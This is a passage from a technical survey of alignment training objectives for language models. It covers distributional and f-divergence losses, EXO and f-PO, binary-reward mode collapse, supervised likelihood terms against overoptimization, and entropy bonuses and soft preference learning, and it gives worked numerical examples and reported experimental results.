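Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from requirements instead of a reward. For example, every text must be about sports, and half of them must mention a woman. Among all distributions that meet the requirements, their target is the one with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). When every output must pass the same test, the target is the reference policy with the failing outputs removed:

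p(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z

Here b(y) is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, and Z is the share of the reference policy's outputs that pass.

They fit this target by minimizing forward KL from the target, KL(p‖π), which means raising the average log-probability of samples from p. Since p is hard to sample from, they draw each output from a proposal distribution q and correct with a weight:

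θ ← θ + η · [π_ref(y) b(y) / q(y)] · ∇ log π(y)

θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the step size. Z can be left out because it only rescales the step. The proposal starts as the reference policy, and the current policy replaces it whenever an estimate shows that the policy has come closer to the target.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 8% and 2% to two acceptable answers, and the other 90% to unacceptable ones. The target distribution then assigns the acceptable answers 80% and 20%. At first q = π_ref, so the weight is b(y) and the update is ordinary supervised training on the acceptable samples.

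Suppose the policy, which now also serves as the proposal, later gives the common answer 60%, the rare one 5% and unacceptable ones 35%. The weights are 0.08/0.60 = 0.13 for the common answer, 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 for the rare one and zero for the rest. The rare answer comes up a twelfth as often but has three times the weight, so the two answers contribute to the update in the target's ratio of 4 to 1. If each answer had its own adjustable score (a logit), the average step would change the three scores in proportion to p − π, or +0.20, +0.15 and −0.35. A policy gradient that rewarded passing outputs, with no penalty, would change them by +0.21, +0.02 and −0.23, which would do almost nothing to restore the rare answer.

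The method starts slowly when few outputs pass the filter. One filter that Khalifa and colleagues tried required the word "amusing", which appeared in about 6 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts. Samples without the word have no weight, so they let the proposal distribution improve during training.

They tested 17 filters on GPT-2, for single words, topics and classifier labels. Compared with PPO under a reverse KL penalty, their method came closer to the target and produced more varied text. Its pass rate was slightly lower, and still below 100% after 30,000 steps. With a filter for very positive text, 80% of the PPO policy's 10,000 samples were one of two sentences. PPO had failed to fit its own target, which kept the relative probabilities of passing texts the same as in GPT-2 because they all had the same reward.

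Requirements on proportions work similarly. A GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%. The target distribution that meets this requirement multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman by 0.926/0.074, or 12.5. The trained model reached about 36%. A reverse KL penalty with β = 1 has the same target distribution if each biography of a woman has a reward of log 12.5 = 2.53, so the method contributes a way to find that reward.

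### Other divergences as the loss

Go and colleagues extended the approach to any f-divergence and called the result f-DPG. Let t = π(y)/p(y), the policy's probability of an output divided by the target's. They prove that the gradient of the divergence is the average of f′(t) ∇ log π(y) over the policy's samples, so training is an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(t) as the reward. The table gives this reward, shifted for the first three losses so that it is zero when t = 1. The shift doesn't bias the gradient.

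| Loss | Output at 1/100 of its target probability | Output at 100 times its target probability | Output the target excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from the target | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL to the target | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a huge reward for outputs the policy produces far too rarely, but only a small penalty for outputs it produces too often or should never produce. Reverse KL puts no limit on the penalty for outputs the policy should never produce. Jensen-Shannon rewards underproduced outputs about as much as reverse KL does but keeps its penalties small.

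Go and colleagues compared the four losses on 13 tasks, including less biased text, factually consistent summaries and code that compiles. No loss was best on every task, and each traded alignment against diversity differently. Jensen-Shannon often balanced the two well, and it frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when they measured success by forward KL from the target. The forward KL runs therefore can't have reached the minimum of their own loss. Rewards as large as 99 on rare samples make training noisy, which could well be why. The differences persisted in models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which are still very small by current standards.

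### EXO and f-PO

DPO derives its target from a reverse KL penalty but fits that target with a forward KL loss. Let s = σ(m), where m is the DPO margin. Then s is the policy's implied probability that the preferred response wins. The label sets the target for s at 1, so the DPO loss, −log s, is the forward KL from the label to the policy's prediction.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces EXO, a method that keeps DPO's target but fits the policy to it with reverse KL. EXO draws K responses from the fine-tuned model, then turns their rewards into one probability distribution over those responses and the policy's log ratios into another. It minimizes the reverse KL between the two. Normalizing over K samples avoids computing Z.

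Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, allow any f-divergence. For a labeled pair, their loss is

(1 − ε) f(s/(1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − s)/ε)

where ε is a small constant that softens the label. With f(u) = −log u this becomes DPO as ε shrinks to zero, and with f(u) = u log u it is EXO. They use the names the other way round, so their "reverse KL" is forward KL from the target here.

EXO has to soften its labels because an unsoftened label gives the losing response a probability of zero, which makes the reverse KL infinite. Softened labels distort the target when people disagree. Suppose 73% of labelers prefer response A. The DPO loss, averaged over their labels, is lowest when the policy also gives A a 73% chance of winning. The reverse KL loss averages the log-odds of the labels instead, so with ε = 0.001 it is lowest at 96%. The two losses therefore have the same target when computed from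 actual rewards, but not from single votes.

Han and colleagues tested f-PO on Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to compare the model's outputs with the responses labelers preferred. They took all the other rows of the table from the EXO work.

| Method | Summaries, from labels | Dialogue, from labels | Summaries, from a reward model | Dialogue, from a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5% | 37.0% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
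| EXO | 55.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| f-PO | 61.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| PPO | – | – | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 samples | – | – | 60.0% | 63.0% |

The DPO baseline looks weak. In the retest by Kim and colleagues, which used the same base model and the same kind of comparison, DPO won 48.5% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues, although the prompts may have differed. Some of the 14-point gap between DPO and EXO on dialogue could therefore come from tuning. f-PO did best with an α-divergence at α = 0.1, which is close to EXO's reverse KL.

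On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, f-PO beat SimPO's published length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Han and colleagues reported results for the best of several α values. They also used SimPO's length-adjusted score, which omits the reference policy, so the runs provide little evidence about how best to fit a target built from π_ref.

### When the reward is only right or wrong

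Reasoning models often learn from a checker that gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The natural target is then the filtered model, the reference policy restricted to correct outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the tilted policy approaches the filtered model as β shrinks to zero. How small β has to be depends on the share A of the reference policy's outputs that pass. The tilted policy's pass rate is

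A exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A exp(1/β)]

A pass rate of 90% therefore requires β = 0.23 if A is 10%, but β = 0.45 if A is 50%.

Developers can't train a policy to match the filtered model directly with reverse KL. Reverse KL averages log(π/p) over the policy's outputs, which is infinite for any output the policy might produce but the target excludes. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so the loss is infinite for every policy, good or bad. Developers can only approach the filtered model by lowering β.

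This becomes risky if the model can't represent the filtered model. The objective is the pass rate minus β KL(π‖π_ref), so as β falls, a small advantage in pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference gives 10%, 22% and 18% to three correct answers and 25% to each of two wrong ones. One policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another puts 88% on a single correct answer and passes 98% of the time. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but that doesn't help if training can't reach it. Concentrating on one answer is easier, since the model only has to learn which token comes next at each step.

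Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy generates the last token based only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered model. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

The model's limits don't fully explain the collapse. A policy that always started and ended with 0 but varied the middle token would also pass every time, and it would be closer to the reference than one that produced only 000. It would score better on the objective at every β, so the final stage of the collapse must come from the path training took. Dymetman found a similar effect in a model that could represent the filtered model. It still collapsed at small β, but much less when training started from a solution found at a larger β. He calls the link between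 small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

Forward KL from the filtered model is finite, and Khalifa and colleagues used it as their loss. It penalizes a policy for neglecting correct outputs, but it penalizes wrong ones only for taking probability away from correct ones. In the three-token example, the best policy under forward KL preserved variety but learned very little, passing 39% of the time compared with about 35% for the reference. α-divergences allow a compromise. Dymetman reports that a 2026 study by Kruszewski and colleagues, which he co-authored, found that outputs became more diverse but less precise as the loss moved towards forward KL.

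### Making probability proportional to reward

Another family of methods aims to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Generative flow networks introduced this goal, and FlowRL applies a flow-based method to reinforcement learning. These methods typically need extra components, such as a learned normalizing constant. When rewards are 0 or 1, their target makes all correct outcomes equally likely, whereas the filtered model keeps the reference policy's proportions.

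Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same goal by changing the reward. They show that when training maximizes average reward, the push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). This is why the common answer in the filter example got 12 times the push of the equally correct rare one. They present collapse as inevitable even with a KL penalty, but their theorem only covers maximizing average reward without one, and adding a reverse KL penalty changes the optimum.

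Their remedy divides each sample's reward by the share of samples in its group that reach the same outcome. Suppose every correct sample has a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome while 4 reach another. The rewards become 1.33 for each of the 12 and 4 for each of the 4, so the total for each outcome is 16. The method requires outcomes that recur, because if all 16 samples reached different outcomes, every reward would grow by the same factor and their relative sizes would stay the same.

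They added this to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, and called the result IPS-GRPO. They tested it on problems with a known set of valid answers and measured the share of those answers that the trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
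| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL's poor result here comes from a test of a competing method. In a separate grid task, FlowRL ended as far from the reward-proportional target as plain GRPO did, to the two digits reported. This is odd for a method designed to reach that target, and may mean FlowRL was poorly configured. The 43.9% for IPS-GRPO was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and clipping threshold, and the lowest was 17.6%.

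### A wrong target

None of these losses corrects a wrong reward. In the three-answer example, a policy trained with any loss to match the tilted target exactly gives the bad answer a probability of 47%. Its average true reward falls to 0.34, below the reference policy's 0.39. A policy that stopped partway to the target could have done better.

The choice of target affects how much damage a checker's error can do. The filtered model never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/A, where A is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that pass. If 10% pass, a one-in-a-million answer that fools the checker becomes a one-in-100,000 answer. A reward-proportional target would give that false answer the same probability as each correct one, so if there were nine correct outcomes, the false one would have a target probability of 10%. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity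 can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favors them.

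## Does a supervised likelihood term prevent overoptimization?

Several versions of DPO also include forward KL from a target distribution, by adding −log π(y_w|x), the supervised loss for imitating the preferred response. This term counteracts DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) proves that it can also prevent overoptimization, but the proof needs an assumption that language models may not meet.

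### How a preferred response loses probability

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, both can fall while the loss improves, as long as the rejected response's ratio falls further. With β = 0.1:

| Log ratio, preferred | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 |
| −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 |
| −20 | −60 | 4 | 0.018 |

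The last row has the lowest loss, even though the preferred response's probability has fallen to 2 billionths of its original value. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers that report this kind of fall, called likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data.

The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which is smallest when π(b) = 0, for any positive π(a). A policy that splits its probability equally between a and c therefore has the same loss as one that always gives a. Once −log π(a) is added to the loss, only the policy that always gives a is optimal.

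The preference loss allows the preferred response to become less likely but doesn't by itself cause this. If each response had its own adjustable score, every training step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected response's by the same amount and leave all others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. But a language model computes all its responses from the same parameters, so a step that makes one response less likely can do the same to similar ones. *DPO-Shift* names similarity between the paired responses as an important factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the preferred response could become less likely even when a model trained on one prompt with single-token responses. When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the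 preferred token.

A fall in likelihood is not always harmful, as *Unintentional Unalignment* points out. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. If 73% of labelers prefer a response and the model implies 90%, the response should lose probability. It should also lose probability if the policy has found better answers. Liu and colleagues treat falling likelihood as a consequence of overoptimization, since overrated responses take probability from the rest. But the likelihood of preferred responses can't show whether the responses that gained probability are better or worse.

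### What the supervised term measures

Let p_w be the distribution of preferred responses. The average of the supervised term is

E[−log π(y_w|x)] = KL(p_w‖π) + H(p_w)

where H(p_w) is the entropy of the preferred responses, which training can't change. Minimizing the term therefore minimizes the forward KL from the preferred responses to the policy. If the samples come from the reference policy instead, the term is the forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), up to a constant.

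Suppose training moves a fraction ε of the policy's probability from the labeled responses to unlabeled ones, reducing each labeled response's probability by the same factor. The DPO loss does not change, but the supervised term rises by −log(1 − ε), which is 0.69 when half the probability moves and 4.6 when 99% does. Even a small weight on the supervised term therefore favors the labeled responses. It does this even if the unlabeled responses are better, so it can also keep a policy from improving on its data.

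The supervised likelihood term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes log π(y_w|x). Two earlier methods from 2024, Smaug and ORPO, included similar terms, but Liu and colleagues say that nobody had explained theoretically why they helped.

### Deriving the term from an adversarial reward

Liu and colleagues begin with a pessimistic objective. They look for the policy that maximizes

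min over r of { η E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a *baseline policy*, L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function r on the labels, and η sets the balance between the two parts. Subtracting the baseline's reward is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

For each candidate policy, the minimum selects a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but gives the policy as small an advantage over the baseline as possible. Lowering a response's reward makes the fit worse if the data contain many comparisons involving that response, but not if they contain none. A policy therefore gains little by moving towards responses that the data don't cover.

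Solving a separate minimization for every policy would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. That policy is the exponentially tilted one from earlier sections, and its reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). The problem becomes

min over r of { η E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L(r) }

They then substitute DPO's formula for the reward. Its log Z term cancels the one above, and the part that contains π_ref(y₀|x) doesn't depend on the policy being trained. What remains is

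ηβ E[−log π(y₀|x)] + DPO loss

This method is called *regularized preference optimization* (RPO). If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, as in the paper's experiments, the first part is the supervised term.

With one baseline response per pair, training pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up with strength β[σ(−m) + η], where m is the DPO margin, and pushes that of the rejected response down with strength βσ(−m). DPO alone pushes equally hard in both directions, and changing β changes both pushes for a given pair but keeps them equal. Adding η makes the upward push larger, and the supervised part of that push, βη, continues after DPO's has faded.

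### What Liu and colleagues prove

Their main theorem covers the original objective, in which the policy is chosen before the reward function. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. With β = 1/√N and a suitable η, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) ι + 4 KL(competitor‖π_ref)] / (4√N)

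with high probability. N is the number of comparisons, and ι grows slowly with the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the competitor and the baseline. It can't exceed the largest ratio between how often those two policies would produce a pair of responses and how often the pair occurs in the data.

The data therefore need to cover only the policy one wants to compete with, a property called *single-policy concentrability*. Huang and colleagues write that guarantees for PPO and DPO instead depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could produce.

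The constants are large, however. With R = 1, C = 2, 1,000 candidate reward functions, 95% confidence and 60,000 comparisons, the theorem allows a shortfall of about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million comparisons, and reaching the same absolute shortfall with R = 5 would take more than 2 million times as many. The theorem shows which kind of coverage matters, but it can't be used to predict how well a real training run will do.

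Extending the guarantee to RPO requires that reversing the order of maximization and minimization doesn't change the answer. Liu and colleagues prove this when the set of reward functions is compact and the objective is "convex-like" over it. The second condition holds if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its reward functions. Linear reward models have this property. The guarantee also holds for a different distribution of prompts if no prompt is much more common than it was in training.

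Shicong Cen and colleagues proposed a related objective in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024). According to Huang and colleagues, the guarantee Cen's group proved is similar but covers only linear models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) dispute the guarantee's strength, arguing that it still contains a factor that depends on coverage of all policies. For online training, where the model can collect new comparisons, Xie and colleagues (2024) reverse the sign of the supervised term to encourage exploration, and their result doesn't need convexity.

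### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the set of reward functions is not convex. They reuse the earlier example of a safe answer, a poor one and two rare ones, but give each rare answer a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The only two candidate reward functions are the true one and one that swaps the rare answers' rewards.

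The probability that neither rare answer appears in the data is at least 6%. In that case, both reward functions fit the labels equally well. The supervised term can't separate them either, because the two resulting policies differ only in which rare answer they make more likely, and the reference policy gives both rare answers the same probability. RPO may therefore choose the wrong reward function. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the resulting policy gives the bad rare answer a 96% probability.

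The original objective avoids this mistake. If the policy favors one rare answer, the minimum is reached at a reward function that makes that answer worthless, so the safe answer is the better choice. Reversing the order removes this protection because the policy is then optimized for a fixed reward function.

Convexity would restore it, because a convex set of reward functions would also contain the average of the two. The average gives both rare answers and the safe answer a reward of 0.5. It fits the labels equally well and has a much smaller Z, so RPO would select it, and its optimal policy gives the safe answer with 99.8% probability.

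Tuning β or the weight of the supervised term doesn't solve the problem. The two policies are tied at any weight. A larger β would limit the damage, but Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which it keeps the policy too close to the reference. They prove that the shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is at most 1/(2 log n), and at least a constant divided by log n when β is larger. On the same problem, χPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

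In their proof, Huang and colleagues assume that ties are resolved in favor of the wrong reward function, but breaking ties at random would still select it half the time. They also average the supervised term over the reference policy's answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' experiments use preferred responses. Using preferred responses would not break the tie, because both policies give the same probability to every answer that appears in the data.

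A more important limitation of the counterexample is that training can choose between only two policies, and both put most of their probability on an answer that never appeared in the data. The supervised term would favor a policy that kept to the safe answer. Neither of the two does, but a large language model could represent one that does. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for RPO without convexity, but it doesn't show that large models fail in this way.

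The December 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' paper states the convexity condition but doesn't respond to the objection. Barla and colleagues accept the objection and list the guarantee as applying only to convex classes.

Another objection to RPO is that it requires knowledge of the distribution that produced the data, which developers often lack. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. This objection seems stronger against χPO, whose theory assumes that the responses came from the reference policy. RPO's supervised term needs only samples of preferred responses, which the dataset contains.

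Barla and colleagues also seem to overestimate how much data RPO needs. They measure coverage by C*, the average of π²/π_data² under the data distribution π_data, where π is the competitor. In their detailed comparison, RPO's data requirement grows with the fourth power of C*, but in a footnote it grows with the square. When the baseline is the data distribution, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives C² ≤ C*, which supports the square. They give the same dependence for χPO when C* is unknown.

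### Experiments with DPO and RPO

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral on UltraFeedback and one from Gemma on a smaller dataset. During training, the preferred responses had clearly higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO. GPT-4 judged the models' answers.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
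| Wins against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better on every measure, but most of the differences are small. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and either result could be due to chance. For Mistral, adjusting for length reduced RPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.7 points to 2.1, which suggests longer answers account for part of it. The DPO baseline's length-adjusted score for Mistral was well above the 13.2% of the officially released DPO model, so the baseline was not weak. However, Liu and colleagues tuned η on held-out data and kept β the same for both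 methods, and their configuration lists a single random seed.

The strength of the supervised term in these runs is uncertain. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005. If η is multiplied by β, as in their formula, the supervised gradient on the preferred response starts at 1% of DPO's and doesn't match it until the model ranks the pair correctly with 99.5% confidence. If 0.005 is instead the full weight on −log π and β is 0.01, the two gradients are equal at the first step.

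A separate experiment with Gemma gave the supervised term a weight of 0.2 and divided it by the number of tokens in the response. RPO solved 49.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference model. On basic Python problems, RPO and DPO both scored 54.2%, although RPO led by 2.4 points on a harder version. The math gain is the clearest benefit in the paper, but imitating the preferred answers may have been enough to produce it, since the paper reports no run with the supervised loss alone.

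Barla and colleagues later compared DPO plus a supervised term with χPO and with their own method, PEPO. PEPO trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favors responses that are likely under all of them. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors.

| Model | DPO plus supervised term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.7% ± 1.6 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 76.1% ± 1.5 |
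| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 72.4% ± 1.6 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |

The supervised term did about as well as χPO on Llama but 10 points worse on Mistral. In the same experiments, plain DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wasn't the best one. The table lists each method's result at its best checkpoint, so we can't tell from it whether the supervised term prevented a similar decline.

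## What does an entropy bonus add to the penalty?

A supervised term pulls the policy towards particular answers. An entropy bonus spreads probability over more answers, whatever they are. Reverse KL already contains such a bonus, as writing out its logarithm shows:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) is its cross-entropy with the reference, which is high when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference. A reverse KL penalty gives both terms the same weight. With separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy, the objective becomes

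E[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

This α has nothing to do with the α-divergences. Collecting everything under one logarithm, as before, gives

−α Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α))]

so the best policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α). Setting α = β gives back exponential tilting. Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary KL penalty leads to the same formula, with α equal to the sum of the two coefficients. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use that combination to stabilize a contest between a model that inserts errors into solutions and one that detects them.

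Raising α above β divides the reward by a larger number, as a larger β would in ordinary KL. It also flattens the reference distribution by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. This is equivalent to a reverse KL penalty of strength α towards the flattened reference.

Take the earlier dull, good and overrated bad answers, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5:

| Weights | Dull | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
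| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| α = 1, β = 1 (reverse KL) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| α = 10, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| α = 2, β = 2 (reverse KL) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Doubling the entropy weight alone evens out the probabilities but leaves the bad answer at 40%, while doubling both weights cuts it to 9%. The difference comes from the flattened reference, which starts the bad answer at 6.7% instead of 1%.

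### Soft preference learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, built separate weights into DPO. Solving the new optimum for the reward and putting it into Bradley-Terry gives the loss of *soft preference learning* (SPL):

−log σ( α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

SPL was motivated by how the KL penalty handles disagreement among labelers. If a share p of labelers prefers one of two answers, the fitted rewards make exp(r) proportional to p for that answer and to 1 − p for the other. The tilted policy is then proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β) for the first answer and π_ref · (1 − p)^(1/β) for the second. With an 80–20 split, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the majority's answer gets a probability of 99.9999%. SPL changes the exponent to 1/α, so α = 1 restores the 80–20 split.

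The small β is enough to explain this, since reverse KL with β = 1 would also give 80%, although Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself. Separate weights matter when the reference strongly favors one answer. Suppose it gives the majority's answer a probability of only 10%. Reverse KL with β = 1 then produces that answer 31% of the time, whereas SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces it 76% of the time, because SPL gives the reference much less weight.

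In practice, SPL worked best between α = β and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some overweighting of the majority is useful when labels are noisy, because it works like a majority vote. Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in HH, the dialogue dataset used for training, and much of that disagreement was probably random error.

### SPL against a higher sampling temperature

Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and renormalizes, and developers usually increase t to get more varied output. The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum with the same operation applied to the probabilities of whole responses, using α/β as a "global" temperature.

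Token-level temperature harms long texts because each token is another chance to sample an implausible one. Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 99.9%, and 50,000 implausible tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At t = 1.4, their combined probability rises to 14%. In one of the paper's examples, a DPO model writing a two-sentence story at that temperature switched to fragments of computer code partway through.

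For the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and SPL offered a better trade-off than token-level temperature on all nine pairs. It also beat min-p, top-p and top-k, which discard unlikely tokens before sampling, on six pairs.

On math, the benefit depended on difficulty. Each model gave up to 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL with 128 samples solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature, and it matched DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 128 attempts succeeds 12% of the time. Raising the chance to 0.3% makes that 32%, while an easy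 problem that falls from 90% to 80% per attempt is still almost certain to be solved.

SPL also reduced overconfidence on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Training with DPO worsened the model's calibration, but higher global temperatures made it better than the starting model's. Temperatures slightly above 1 also improved accuracy. However, Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling already works well for single-token answers.

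These runs don't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the labels moving the model less. With equal reference probabilities, reaching 90% confidence in a label takes a change of 22 nats in the log-odds under DPO at β = 0.1, but only 11 under SPL at α = 0.2 or DPO at β = 0.2. Every run used β = 0.1, so DPO with a larger β wasn't tested and might have matched some of SPL's gains. Fairer representation of minorities can't explain the gains at low global temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, which worked relatively well in all the math tests, the 80% majority in the earlier example would still get 99.999% of the probability.

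### Why entropy doesn't guard against reward errors

Global temperature preserves the ranking of individual texts, but it can still move most of the probability to nonsense, because there are far more nonsensical texts than sensible ones. Suppose the reference spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over 1,000 sensible answers and the other 0.1% evenly over a trillion nonsensical strings, and the reward model scores them all equally. Under reverse KL, the optimal policy is the reference at any β. With α twice β, the nonsense gets 99.9% of the probability. To bring that share back to 0.1%, the reward model would have to score the nonsense 13.8α points below the sensible answers, even though the nonsense is unlike anything in its training data.

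The trained SPL models never wrote mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. They probably never came near this optimum, since they started from a fluent model and their loss used only labeled responses.

Setting β to zero removes the reference and makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r/α), as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Any two texts with the same reward are then equally likely, even if one is garbled. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that repeating DPO's derivation from this optimum leads to the core of SimPO, the DPO variant with no reference policy. SimPO's division by response length and its target margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation.

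SimPO does well on fixed preference data, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the same objective would work when the policy learns from its own samples. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and added −(β/length) log π(y|x) to the proxy reward, where β is the entropy coefficient. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

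At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty worked, all three models overoptimized at every coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but it did about as well with the coefficient at zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and even at half that rate, and never beat its starting point. The largest model was stable at 10⁻⁷. The entropy bonus grew during training in the runs that failed and shrank in the stable ones.

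The explanation is that the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose a garbled 50-token summary has a log-probability of −200 under the reference, and the policy raises it to −100. The KL penalty subtracts 100β from the summary's reward, but the length-adjusted entropy term still adds 2β because the summary remains unlikely in absolute terms. Çağatan and Akgün write that the entropy term has no "restoring force" that returns a drifting policy to the reference. They also tried limiting the size of each update, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimized when they tightened PPO's limit on changes in probability to 0.0001.

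Further experiments reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalized entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but no coefficient produced stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each configuration ran with a single seed, so the unexpected instability of the middle-sized model, the least stable of the three, could be due to chance. The evidence that entropy contributes to the failures is also partly correlational.

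### Why entropy falls in reasoning training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker scores each answer, so reward errors are less of a concern. Entropy matters because the model learns only from answers it samples, and it stops finding new solutions once those answers are all alike. Entropy here usually means the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions.

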